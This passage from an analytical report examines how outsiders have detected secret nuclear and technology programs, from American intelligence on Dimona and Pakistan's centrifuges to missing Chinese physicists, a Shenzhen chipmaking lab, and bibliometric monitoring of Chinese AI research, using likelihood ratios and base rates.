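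| Prediction and outcome | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Would seek weapons, and did | 14 | 43 |
| Would seek weapons, but didn't (false alarm) | 18 | 8 |
| Would not seek weapons, and didn't | 7 | 92 |
| Would not seek weapons, but did (miss) | 4 | 13 |

In the late 1950s, analysts predicted a weapons effort in 78% of the cases where one followed and in 72% of the cases where none did. The likelihood ratio of such a prediction was about 1.1, so it was nearly worthless as evidence. In the 1960s the figures were 77% and 8%, a ratio of almost 10. The ratio rose because analysts stopped expecting weapons efforts from countries like Belgium, Canada and Japan, not because they got better at recognising countries that would seek the bomb. These ratios are rough, partly because many of the judgments are about the same few countries.

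Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures and rules out several other explanations. The improvement came before President Kennedy made the subject a priority. The new Corona spy satellites mostly photographed countries other than those where the estimates improved. The share of judgments too vague to test didn't grow, so analysts didn't raise their score by becoming vaguer.

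These scores are for judgments of intention, which can be right even when analysts know nothing about the facilities. Nine of the 11 testable judgments about Israel were correct, yet the United States took nearly three years to identify the reactor Israel was building for its weapons program.

### Dimona

In 1955 Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, ordered a secret study of how to build a nuclear program that could produce explosives. France agreed in October 1957 to supply a large reactor for making plutonium, and construction began near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in early 1958. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) uses declassified documents to trace how American officials missed the project.

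In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told an American diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor. Analysts assumed he meant a small research reactor that an American company was building at Soreq. The State Department filed the diplomat's report under research and development instead of nuclear energy, where a specialist would have looked.

In June 1959 Norwegian officials told an American atomic energy official that Norway was selling heavy water to Israel. They did not mention the quantity, 20 tons. Even so, this should have been the best clue, because the Soreq reactor used ordinary water and the sale therefore suggested another reactor. But the memorandum about the conversation stayed at the middle levels of two agencies, and the CIA did not see it until December 1960.

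The first known American report of the Dimona reactor came in late July 1960, when an employee of the company that had built the Soreq reactor told embassy officials that the French were building a reactor near Beersheba. He had heard this from an Israeli oil executive. Washington asked for more information, but only as a routine priority. That September, when Americans on a helicopter tour asked about the construction site, their Israeli host said it was a textile plant. In November Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from Michigan who was visiting Israel as a consultant, concluded that his hosts were secretly building a plutonium reactor. American intelligence analysts judged in an estimate of 8 December that producing plutonium for weapons was at least one of the reactor's major purposes.

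A post-mortem dated 31 January 1961 found that analysts could have understood what Israel was doing at least a year earlier if they had properly interpreted the available information. The main problem was that reports had gone astray or nobody had put them together.

American intelligence agencies judged Israel's Dimona site correctly in 1960, then became less certain. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes a December 1960 report that stated unequivocally that Dimona was for weapons and would include a plant to extract plutonium. Every known American intelligence report after that treated the extraction plant as an open question until the late 1960s.

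### Pakistan's inverters

In 1972, Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons. In an August 1974 estimate, American analysts expected Pakistan to "press ahead" with a program. According to the National Security Archive, they also wrote that a country was "highly unlikely" to develop centrifuges secretly "without our getting some indications of it". They were right, but the people who received the indications did not act on them.

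Centrifuge motors need a high-frequency electricity supply, which devices called inverters can provide. In 1975 Pakistan approached Emerson, an American company with a factory in Britain, about buying some. That October, Dutch officials mentioned the approach at a security meeting of Urenco, the European enrichment company whose centrifuge designs the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole. According to a British letter summarised in *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), nobody proposed further action because the inverter model was unclassified and so didn't suggest a leak, inverters have many ordinary uses, and officials did not regard Pakistan as a "sensitive" country.

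The possible ordinary uses were a good reason to give the order a low likelihood ratio. The last reason relied on an outdated starting probability, because American analysts had been expecting a Pakistani weapons program for over a year. Their suspicion and the European knowledge of the order would have been much more informative together.

By 1976 the British government suspected that the inverters Pakistan wanted were for centrifuges, but it found no law to stop the export. Pakistan later asked for more. In March 1978 the British raised the matter in Washington, where a State Department official told them the United States had no information about Pakistani centrifuge work (Locke (1978), in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*).

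American analysts had concentrated on plutonium because Pakistan was trying to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. They had also expected China to use plutonium, and were surprised when its first bomb, in 1964, used enriched uranium. Iraq later surprised them similarly by using calutrons to enrich uranium.

In 1978 Frank Allaun, a member of Parliament, warned the British trade department about the inverters. Emerson refused to give up a £1.25 million contract for 12 of them, according to *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023). Britain banned such exports that autumn and asked other suppliers to do the same, but Burr suggests these steps were too limited and came too late. Pakistan already had similar inverters, engineers trained to repair them and enough design information to have more made, according to *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023).

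Bollfrass found that agencies were less accurate in judging programs that relied heavily on imports, even though foreign suppliers should be easy to watch. Pakistan suggests one reason, since its own industry was a poor guide to what it could build with bought parts and stolen designs. Montgomery stresses the opposite danger of overestimating programs that receive foreign help, because Libya and Iraq had plenty of it and still failed. If imports help some programs succeed but not others, purchases are a poor measure of a program's progress.

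### How long programs stayed hidden

The table gives approximate dates for programs in six countries. Iraq appears twice because outsiders discovered its two main enrichment methods at different times. The start of work is the date of either a decision to seek weapons or the first official research.

| Program | Work began | Outsiders first suspected it | First known clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1939 | 1939 | Halt to uranium sales |
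| United States | 1940 | 1941 | Reports from Soviet intelligence sources |
| Soviet Union | 1942 | By 1946 | Unclear; calcium orders confirmed it |
| Israel | 1955 | 1960 | Conversation with a contractor's employee |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1974; centrifuges in 1976 | India's 1974 nuclear test gave it a motive; inverter order |
| Iraq, centrifuges | About 1981 | By 1988 | Purchases of parts |
| Iraq, calutrons | About 1981 | 1991 | An engineer who fled; photographs of magnet parts |

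Something that stopped was the first known clue only in the German case. The missing American fission papers came after the spies' reports.

With the 1976 date for Pakistan and the earlier discovery for Iraq, the gaps are zero, one, four, five, four and seven years, with a median of four. That median would be very uncertain even if these six countries were a random sample. The chance of all six values falling on the same side of the true median would be 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%, so a 97% confidence interval would run from the shortest gap, zero years, to the longest, seven.

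The dates used to measure how long detection took are also debatable. Israel's gap is five years if counted from Ben-Gurion's decision, but about two and a half if counted from the start of construction. Pakistan's is two years if a general expectation of a weapons program counts as detection, and six if the gap ends when the Americans discovered the centrifuge effort in 1978.

### Programs that nobody found

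The table can't include programs that no outsider ever discovered, so the typical gap is probably longer than the table shows. Undiscovered programs also inflate the agencies' accuracy scores. If analysts wrongly conclude that a country has no program, and the program is never discovered, later researchers will count that judgment as correct.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agencies find 12 programs and judge 188 other countries to have none, but four of those 188 have programs that nobody ever discovers. A researcher would score all 200 judgments as correct, when the true figure is 98%. The researcher would overstate accuracy only slightly, but would also put the detection rate at 100%, when the agencies found only 12 of 16 programs, or 75%. A high accuracy score is therefore a poor guide to the chance of detecting a program.

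Probably few undiscovered programs came close to a bomb, because producing the material usually takes large plants and many people. According to Baker, the programs that early international inspections missed were abandoned or discovered before any produced a weapon. But Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the final steps of making a weapon can take place in small laboratories. The record is most likely to be missing design studies and experiments that a government dropped before building anything large.

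### Clues that look obvious afterwards

Once investigators know that a secret program existed, they can easily find the reports that pointed to it. The post-mortem on Dimona listed a mid-1959 report that mentioned the site in the Negev. Analysts had discounted it because its other information was "demonstrably untrue", according to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*. An analyst who believed every report containing a proven falsehood would raise many false alarms, even though discounting this one looks foolish in hindsight. Nobody writes post-mortems on similar reports that turned out to be worthless, so we don't know how many there were, and we would need that number to judge the decision fairly.

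Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic centre, recalled that spy-plane pictures from 1958 had shown a "probable" nuclear site at Dimona, and that President Eisenhower saw them and did not react. If he was right, the failure was mainly one of policy. The post-mortem doesn't mention the pictures, but the omission is weak evidence against him, because Cohen and Burr think the document's fairly low classification may have kept more sensitive information out.

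The British letter dates the first notice of Pakistan's inverters to 1975, but a 1979 newspaper account described in *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023) dates the British discovery of the purchase to 1977. If André Gsponer's 1979 suspicion of an Iraqi calutron program counts as the discovery, Iraq's gap would be negative.

### A rough base rate

If 25 states have tried to develop nuclear weapons, that number equals about 13% of the United Nations' current 193 members. This is only a rough base rate for secret programs, because some of the 25 were hardly secret and others may be missing from the list. The 25 attempts also span more than sixty years, during which between 100 and 190 states existed at any time, so the chance that a given state would start a program in a given year was about 0.2% to 0.4%.

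The rate of seeking weapons was much higher among the countries that American analysts assessed. In Miller's data for 1960 to 1966, 36% of the judgments were about countries that did seek weapons in the period the estimate covered. Analysts presumably picked many of the countries they assessed because those countries had a dangerous neighbour or the technology to build weapons.

The right starting estimate therefore depends on the question. A clue with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise an estimate of 36% to 84%, and one of 13% to 57%. When the question is whether an ordinary country has started a program this year, the starting estimate is 0.3%, and the same clue would raise it to less than 3%.

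## Scientists who drop out of sight

Rudolf Peierls saw that Germany's physicists were still teaching and concluded that the country had no crash program to build a bomb. Conversely, if a country's leading physicists disappear from public life, it may have put them to work on a weapon. Two Chinese projects, half a century apart, show how well this inference works.

### Wang Ganchang and the Chinese bomb

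Wang Ganchang earned his doctorate in Berlin in 1933 under Lise Meitner. In 1956 he went to Dubna, the Soviet bloc's new nuclear research centre, where he became deputy director and led the group that discovered a new particle in 1959. According to the historian Zuoyue Wang's *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (2010), the Soviet Union indefinitely postponed delivery of the prototype atomic bomb it had promised China in June 1959, and withdrew its advisers a year later. China's leaders then moved Wang Ganchang and other senior physicists, including Peng Huanwu and Zhu Guangya, into the bomb project full time. Popular Chinese accounts add that Wang Ganchang worked on the project under an assumed name.

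Other scientists were less well known to begin with. In January 1961, Yu Min joined a small group working on the theory of the hydrogen bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Caixin Global's *China's 'Father of the H-Bomb' Dies at 93* (2019) reports that he stayed anonymous until 1998. Deng Jiaxian, a bomb designer with a doctorate from Purdue University, became known to the Chinese public only shortly before his death, according to the South China Morning Post.

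The project also took many people who were never famous. Over several years, more than a thousand scientists and technicians moved from Wang Ganchang's institute to a new weapons institute. The historian Wang estimates that half to two thirds of the scientists and engineers in the Chinese Academy of Sciences worked on national security projects in this period.

### What foreign analysts made of it

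American analysts seem to have made little use of these disappearances. The CIA's *The Chinese Communist AE Program* (May 1960) described "possibly a weapons program" and added that evidence for one was lacking. China's leaders had decided to build a bomb more than five years earlier.

By April 1962 the Americans were sure that a program existed. The *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962) relied on aerial photographs, evidence of uranium mining and what analysts could infer about Soviet aid. The declassified text does not use missing physicists as evidence, although it estimates that China had only about 2,000 well-trained, experienced scientists in all fields, of whom some 600 had trained to doctoral level in the West. A few analysts could have tracked a group that small by name.

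The estimate left open how far China would get without Soviet help, and tracking these physicists would have helped answer that. The analysts thought the program would survive but weren't sure how much the economic crisis of 1961 had slowed it. A government winding down its bomb project would hardly have moved its best physicists into it full time.

The estimate did discuss one scientist at length, the rocket expert Qian Xuesen, who had returned from the United States in 1955. It said he ran the Institute of Mechanics in Beijing, where administrative duties, political training and a lack of good junior staff had prevented significant missile research. That may have been true of the institute. But Qian was also the main architect of China's missile program, which had a separate organisation, so his public post revealed little about his missile work.

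The analysts also found gaps in Chinese physics and attributed them to a shortage of trained people and the government's preference for practical work. Both explanations were reasonable, but a physicist who moves to secret work also stops contributing to open research, so outsiders can easily mistake secrecy for a shortage.

In July, the *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963) concluded from new photographs that China had started a more ambitious program than analysts had thought. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The following June, the Scientific Intelligence Committee's *Science and Technology in Communist China Through 1970* (1965) concluded that a major share of the country's scientific and technical resources now supported weapons programs. This was roughly where the missing scientists had gone, but the report came about five years after Wang Ganchang's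 transfer.

Writers outside the American government did publish names. The Taiwan Review's *Mao's Nuclear Base And Prospects* (1966) placed Wang Ganchang, Peng and nine other nuclear scientists in the city of Lanzhou, without giving evidence. It also predicted a second nuclear base near Qinghai Lake, partly because China had closed a highway there and started flights between two cities only 200 kilometres apart. The location was a good guess, although the American study of 1965 had already listed a complex at the lake. But the article also suspected that cloud-making experiments, officially meant to relieve drought, were a way to hide nuclear sites from bombers, and guesses made this readily are bound to be right sometimes.

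In West Germany, Bartke (1975) collected short biographies of China's bomb and rocket scientists in *Die Atom und Raketenforscher der VR China*. He complained that the Chinese press reported practically nothing about them except their institutes, but his list included Wang Ganchang, Peng and Deng Jiaxian, about a decade before most Chinese people had heard of Deng. Foreign universities had records of many of these men, and Bartke's table of where they had studied or worked abroad has more than twenty names. Yu Min, who trained in China, isn't among them. Foreigners had never heard of him, so they could hardly have noticed his disappearance.

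### Purges look the same from outside

Bartke noted that some of his physicists had not appeared in public since the Cultural Revolution, the violent political campaign that Mao Zedong began in 1966. Qian Sanqiang, who directed the institute that had supplied much of the bomb project's staff, came under attack in 1968 and reappeared only in 1973. An analyst who took his absence as a sign of new secret work would probably have been wrong.

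Persecution was so common in China in the late 1960s that a physicist's disappearance was weak evidence of secret weapons work. According to the historian Wang, rebels attacked 131 of the 170 senior scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in the Beijing area. Suppose that 90% of physicists who join a bomb project drop out of sight. If only 5% of other physicists did so in 1960, a disappearance that year had a likelihood ratio of 18. If 75% did so in the late 1960s, the ratio was 1.2. Staying visible wasn't good evidence that a scientist had no role in weapons work either, since Qian Xuesen, a leader of the missile program, kept appearing at official events throughout the worst years.

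The same problem came up in March 2026, when Zhao Xiangeng, a leading nuclear weapons scientist, no longer had a profile on the Chinese Academy of Engineering's website. AzerNEWS' *Top Chinese nuclear, radar and missile experts vanish from engineering body site* (2026) reported that nobody had given an explanation. NTD's *3 Military Tech Experts Removed From China's Top Engineering Academy* connects the removals to a purge of the defence industry. NTD is hostile to the Chinese government, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, Zhao dropped out of sight because his career had ended, unlike Wang Ganchang, who disappeared because he had started weapons work.

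### The chip machine in Shenzhen

The second Chinese project concerns a machine for making computer chips. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype chipmaking machine early that year. Former ASML engineers had built it by copying their old employer's technology. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

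One veteran engineer received a large signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. At the laboratory he recognised former ASML colleagues who also had aliases, and managers told him to use their false names. A second source confirmed the false cards. Most of what is known about the laboratory comes from two anonymous people, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters.

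Several clues to the project were available before the report.

| Clue | Who could see it | Possible ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to recruit chip experts abroad from 2019, with signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan | Readers of government policy documents | China openly wanted a stronger chip industry |
| Huawei recruiters approached ASML staff from at least 2020 | The staff | Ordinary competition for engineers |
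| Eight patent applications on EUV light sources in 18 months, from a team under ASML's former head of light sources | Readers of patent filings | Academic research |
| A state optics institute offered lithography researchers "uncapped" salaries in March 2025 | Visitors to its website | Work on older kinds of lithography |
| Auctions of old ASML equipment, as recently as October 2025 | Users of a Chinese auction site | Chip factories buying used machines and spares |

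Dutch intelligence noticed the general pattern and warned in April 2025 that China was using espionage to get Western technology and was recruiting employees of high-tech companies. But Reuters doesn't mention anyone who had combined the clues and concluded that a prototype existed. The prototype was already running when ASML's chief executive said that same month that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

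He may still turn out to be right about a machine that can make chips commercially. ASML took from 2001 to 2019 to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. The clues were also weak evidence of progress. China's wish to make its own advanced chips was public, and it would have recruited engineers and bought old equipment whether the project was going well or badly. Reuters learned about the prototype from people who knew of it.

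The engineers' disappearance was also harder to notice than Wang Ganchang's. Many had recently retired from ASML, and nobody is surprised when a retired engineer stops attending conferences or moves back to his country of birth. European privacy laws also limit how far ASML can track former employees. The project did not hide everyone, since the former head of light sources was leading a team that filed patents.

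### Fifty missing names a year

Even without purges or secret projects, researchers constantly drop out of the record. They retire, fall ill, change their names or take jobs where they don't publish. Suppose an analyst follows 1,000 researchers, and 5% a year leave the record for reasons like these. About 50 will vanish in the first year. If the departures are independent, the number will usually fall between 36 and 64. After five years about 226 of the original 1,000 will be gone.

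Suppose a secret program takes ten of the 1,000 scientists, including six from a speciality with only 20 members. About 60 scientists vanish that year, which is within the normal range, so nobody could detect the program from the total. A missing scientist picked at random has about a one-in-six chance of being in the program.

The speciality is much more informative. It would normally lose one member a year, but it has lost six or seven. The chance of losing six or more for ordinary reasons is about one in 3,000. Even if the analyst divided all 1,000 people into 50 equal specialities and checked each one, a loss that large would occur by chance only about once in 60 years. About nine in ten of the people missing from this speciality are in the program.

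The calculation depends on people leaving independently, which they often don't. A company may hire a whole team, or a university may close a department. A cluster of departures is therefore a reason to find out where the scientists went. Most ordinary departures leave some trace, such as a new employer or an obituary.

### The missing American scientists of 2026

Unrelated cases can look like a cluster when they are listed together. In April, Axios' *What to know about the missing scientists alarming Congress* (2026) reported on the deaths and disappearances of at least ten people who had worked on American nuclear and space programs. A House committee asked the FBI, NASA and the departments of energy and defence for information. According to Fortune (2026), alarm had grown after a retired general who once commanded the Air Force Research Laboratory went missing in February. The energy secretary,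 Chris Wright, said the government's inquiry had found nothing alarming so far.

Social media users claimed that a group of dead and missing people were all scientists who knew secrets about nuclear research or UFOs, according to *Fact-checking claims about missing, dead scientists* (Tuquero, 2026). But the missing included an administrative assistant at Los Alamos, and the cases went back several years and mixed deaths with disappearances.

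Flam (2026), in *Math and statistics help explain the FBI's 'missing scientists' cases*, argues that such clusters don't require a plot. A rough calculation with invented numbers supports this. If 100,000 Americans could be described as working on nuclear or space programs, and 0.2% of them die each year, 1,000 will die in five years. If only one in a hundred of those deaths seems strange, that makes a list of ten, not counting disappearances.

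Any of the cases could still involve a crime, so each deserves an investigation. But the length of the list isn't evidence of a connection, because the people who compiled it searched a very large group and chose the cases afterwards. Ten losses from a single laboratory team in one year would be much stronger evidence.

### Scientists who turn up somewhere else

A scientist's change of address can sometimes hint at a secret weapons program. In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill that described an atomic bomb in such detail that investigators visited the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell. Campbell supposedly boasted later that he had already known about the bomb project because so many subscribers had changed their addresses to Los Alamos.

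There is no good evidence for this story. A discussion on the Straight Dope message board, *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*, points out that people at Los Alamos had no mailing address there and used a box number in Santa Fe. Other versions of the story name Oak Ridge and Hanford instead. Los Alamos scientists did read the magazine, according to the physicist Edward Teller, so Campbell could have noticed their subscriptions. Many subscriptions going to one box in Santa Fe would have been more conspicuous than the same number going to separate houses. But nobody in the discussion cites a wartime record of this, and from the addresses alone Campbell could have inferred only that people who liked science fiction were moving to New Mexico.

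A better-supported story about Campbell comes from a *New Yorker* interview of August 1945, quoted in the same discussion. He said that when he got a censorship notice about atomic energy, he replied that his magazine had written about atomic bombs for years and that suddenly dropping them would look suspicious. The Army agreed. Georgy Flyorov had become suspicious in this way when fission papers stopped appearing.

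Strider Technologies (2022), an American company, studied scientists' movements more systematically by looking for those who had worked at Los Alamos and then moved to China. It took the idea from a 2017 newspaper article that described a "Los Alamos Club" in Chinese weapons research but gave no details of its members. Strider found 162 returnees. According to OODA Loop, 98 had been postdoctoral researchers and 49 visiting scholars, and neither group has access to the laboratory's most sensitive research. China's main talent recruitment program had selected at least 59 of the returnees.

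Strider sells this kind of analysis, so it has a commercial interest in finding threats. Its co-founder Greg Levesque told Federal News Network that the company collects and processes openly available data for its customers. Outsiders can therefore check its work more easily than they could check a secret source.

The figure of 162 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many Chinese scientists left Los Alamos for other places, or stayed in the United States. Moves to China are common. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions counted 900 scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States in 2010, and about 430 of them (48%) went to mainland China or Hong Kong. By 2021, annual departures had reached 2,621. Some of the increase came from attractive jobs in China, but departures also rose by 75% after the American government began the China Initiative, a campaign against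 Chinese economic espionage, in 2018. A scientist who moved to Beijing in 2020 may have been recruited for military research, or may have left because American investigators made him uncomfortable.

The 59 people in the talent program are better evidence of deliberate recruitment than the other 103, but the program also recruited for civilian research. To show that a returnee works on weapons, an analyst needs evidence about the new job, which the affiliations printed on scientific papers can sometimes provide.

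### Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers

Chinese AI researchers may soon be harder to track in this way. In March 2025 Beijing advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports.

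Many outlets carried the story, but all of their accounts rely on Bloomberg and its unnamed sources. Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report. There is separate evidence that the government is tightening control. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes published rules, in force from July 2026, that restrict sending technical staff abroad.

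Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, explains the travel limits as a way to protect trade secrets, and Beijing also reportedly worries about foreign companies poaching its researchers. A government could have both concerns about entirely commercial work, so the limits don't imply a secret project.

The limits make absence from foreign conferences a much weaker clue. Suppose 90% of researchers on a secret project would miss a year of foreign conferences, and before the limits only 10% of other leading researchers did. An absence then had a likelihood ratio of 9. If the limits keep 60% of the others at home, the ratio falls to 1.5. Clusters of absences are also less useful, because everyone in an important speciality may need permission at the same time. An analyst would do better to look for differences within China, such as a few researchers who stop speaking at domestic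 conferences while their colleagues continue to.

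## Counting papers and patents to follow China's AI research

An analyst can notice a change in what Chinese researchers publish without knowing any of them by name. The usual tool is bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and their authors, affiliations and citations. Flyorov did a small version of this when he looked for fission papers in a library in Voronezh. He had one narrow subject to check, while an analyst following Chinese AI has tens of thousands of papers a year and incomplete records of who wrote them.

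### How a monitoring system works

The first step is to collect records of papers and patents, and no single database has them all. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, chose ten leading conferences to study and found that the commercial database Scopus lacked three of them, including NeurIPS, the best attended of the large AI conferences. To deal with such gaps, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory merges several databases and removes the duplicates.

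Next, the system has to work out who wrote each paper and where they worked. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, extracted this information from 20,549 papers given at two AI conferences, because the standard databases recorded it badly. They found 25,581 different ways of writing an affiliation. Software matched 22,408 of these to 2,648 institutions, and sorting out the doubtful cases by hand took about 35 hours. Even a correct affiliation can be ambiguous. Microsoft Research Asia, the company laboratory with the most papers written jointly with universities, is in China but American-owned.

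The third step is to sort the papers by topic. A category like "machine learning", with nearly 200,000 papers a year, is far too broad to reveal a secret project. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) uses citations to divide all of science into about 100,000 research communities, each averaging roughly 27 papers a year.

The system then needs a baseline for each topic. Databases grow every year, so Klavans and colleagues measured each community's share of all papers instead of its raw count. Otherwise a topic could seem to be growing only because the database had added more journals.

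Finally, the system compares new counts with the baseline. Suppose every community averages 14 papers per half-year and papers appear independently. A community then has about a 3% chance of dropping to seven or fewer, so a system that reported every such drop would produce about 3,000 false alarms each half-year. If it reported only communities that published nothing, it would probably produce no false alarms, but it would miss any program that let a few of the field's authors keep publishing.

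### Delays and missing Chinese sources

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing. If a secret project began in January 2027 and its engineers stopped applying for patents immediately, their earlier applications would keep appearing until the middle of 2028. An analyst would then need perhaps another six months of counts to be sure something had changed. Papers appear sooner, since many AI researchers post theirs online before a conference or journal accepts them.

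Coverage of Chinese-language work is poor. Murdick (2010), in the presentation *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*, counted about 55 million English publications in the main English-language indexes but only 650,000 Chinese ones. The best-known annual count, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, covers only English-language papers.

This matters because Chinese researchers have had reasons to switch from English to Chinese. In 2020 the Chinese government told universities to stop paying cash rewards for papers in international journals and to give more weight to work published in Chinese journals. A group that responded by switching journals would disappear from an English-only count while publishing as much as ever. Foreigners also find Chinese-language publications harder to check than they used to. In 2023 CNKI, the largest Chinese academic database, cut off many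 foreign subscribers from parts of its collection, including dissertations and conference proceedings. Dissertations are a particular loss because they often describe a laboratory's work in more detail than its papers do.

### What the counts show

China is well ahead of the United States in AI research by most measures of quantity, but its lead shrinks or disappears by measures of influence.

| Measure, from Stanford HAI | China | United States |
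|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| AI patents still uncited after ten years | 44% | 19% |

The gap in highly cited papers is closing. In 2021 the United States had 64 of the top 100 and China had 33. (A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.)

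The patent citations probably understate Chinese influence. Inventors everywhere tend to cite patents from their own country, and Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues note in *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents* that Chinese patents lack references to earlier inventions. Chinese inventors who build on each other's work would therefore leave few citations. On the other hand, a granted patent doesn't have to be useful, and Chinese local governments subsidized patents for years.

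Among China's 2024 AI papers with a known affiliation, government institutions produced 25% and companies produced 18%. An analyst watching for a state project can therefore use the state institutes' substantial open output as a baseline.

Author lists can reveal more than paper counts. After the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with its models in January 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution looked up the careers of about 200 researchers listed on its papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions. The study was useful to anyone who had assumed that China's best AI researchers must have trained abroad. But it was possible only because DeepSeek published papers that named its researchers, and it came after the company was famous.

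### Ten thousand missing papers

The AI Index offers a good test case for the mistakes a monitoring system might make. Its 2025 edition put China's share of AI papers at 23.2% for 2023, and the next edition put it at 17.8% for 2024. The world total grew by 6.3% to about 258,000, so China's output seems to have fallen from roughly 56,000 papers to 46,000. That drop is far too large to be chance. Someone looking only at China might conclude that the government had moved a sixth or more of its AI researchers into secret work.

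Other countries' papers disappeared too. The American share of papers fell by 3 percentage points in the same year, more than a quarter of its previous level, while the American share of citations hardly changed. The share of papers with no known country rose to 39.3%, which Stanford HAI thinks probably reflects a change in the database's records. The missing Chinese papers are most likely still in the database, with their country listed as "unknown".

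If the unlabelled papers have the same mix of countries as the rest, China's real share is about 29%. If they don't, it could in principle be anything from 18% to 57%. The index can therefore support the claim that China publishes more AI papers than the United States only if the unlabelled papers aren't disproportionately American, and it is too uncertain to support any claim about a change of a few percent from one year to the next.

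### Has counting ever found a hidden program?

There is no well-documented case of a bibliometric system discovering a secret weapons program. An intelligence agency might keep such a success classified, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that it has never happened. But the published research gives other reasons for doubt.

Some of this research concerns nuclear weapons. *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment* (2012), by Miray Kas and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, used networks of scientific publications to assess countries' nuclear capabilities. *Dynamic Network Analysis of Nuclear Science Literature for Research Influence Assessment* (2023), from the American government laboratory PNNL, assessed the influence of research by studying how collaborations in nuclear science changed over time. Such networks can show which countries have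 the experts to build a bomb and whom those experts work with. That helps to set a starting estimate, but most countries with good nuclear physicists have no weapons program. Peierls could not have learned from a 1939 network of German physicists what they were doing in 1942.

The largest known American effort was the FUSE program, which ran from 2011 to 2017. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid several teams to build software to read scientific papers and patents in English and Chinese and pick out emerging technologies. IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)* states the program's basic hypothesis that emerging technologies leave "discernible traces" in the public literature. That is a reasonable assumption about most technologies, but a government running a secret program tries to keep those traces out of the literature.

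Murdick, the program's first manager, wanted a system that could assess every technical area in the world within 24 hours of a monthly update. Experts would judge whether the areas at the top of its list were worth an analyst's time, and the mid-program target was that more than 80% would be. An area needed about a hundred documents to count. Fission would just have qualified by early 1940, when Turner's review listed 133 references. Software of this kind might well have detected the field's rapid growth, but it was not designed to detect when publication on a subject stopped.

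FUSE's results are hard to summarise because the teams struggled to agree on what success meant. According to Klavans and colleagues, including Murdick, the teams tried many measures over the years. Small counts caused trouble because going from two papers to six counts as tripling. Information from the future also leaked into the software's training data, which makes forecasts look better than they are.

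The program eventually borrowed a standard from weather forecasting. The score is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. A forecaster who issues three storm warnings, one of them right, and misses one other storm scores 1 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 25%. That is about the best forecasters can do three days before a storm. Klavans and colleagues adopted 25% as the threshold for predicting which research communities would grow exceptionally fast over three years. Their method exceeded it in six of nine broad fields of science and in 10 of 11 computing disciplines.

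Babko-Malaya and colleagues at the defence company BAE Systems built a similar system, which used more than 200 indicators to predict which technical terms would become much more common in patents. For Chinese patents, 61% of its predictions were right, and it caught 47% of the terms that did become much more common. For English patents, the figures were 52% and 49%. The team thinks the Chinese predictions were more often right mainly because a larger share of the Chinese terms became much more common. A term's past growth was the best predictor of its future growth.

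These results help an analyst decide what to read. Finding a hidden program is much harder because hidden programs are so rare. Hundreds of research communities grow quickly every year, so software has many examples to learn from, and a false alarm takes up an afternoon. There are only a handful of known cases of hidden programs, such as fission.

### Patents that disappear by order

A government can also hide inventions directly. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications (Gross 2019, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*). An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. Most orders covered fields important to the war, including radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The office cancelled nearly all of them at once when the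 war ended.

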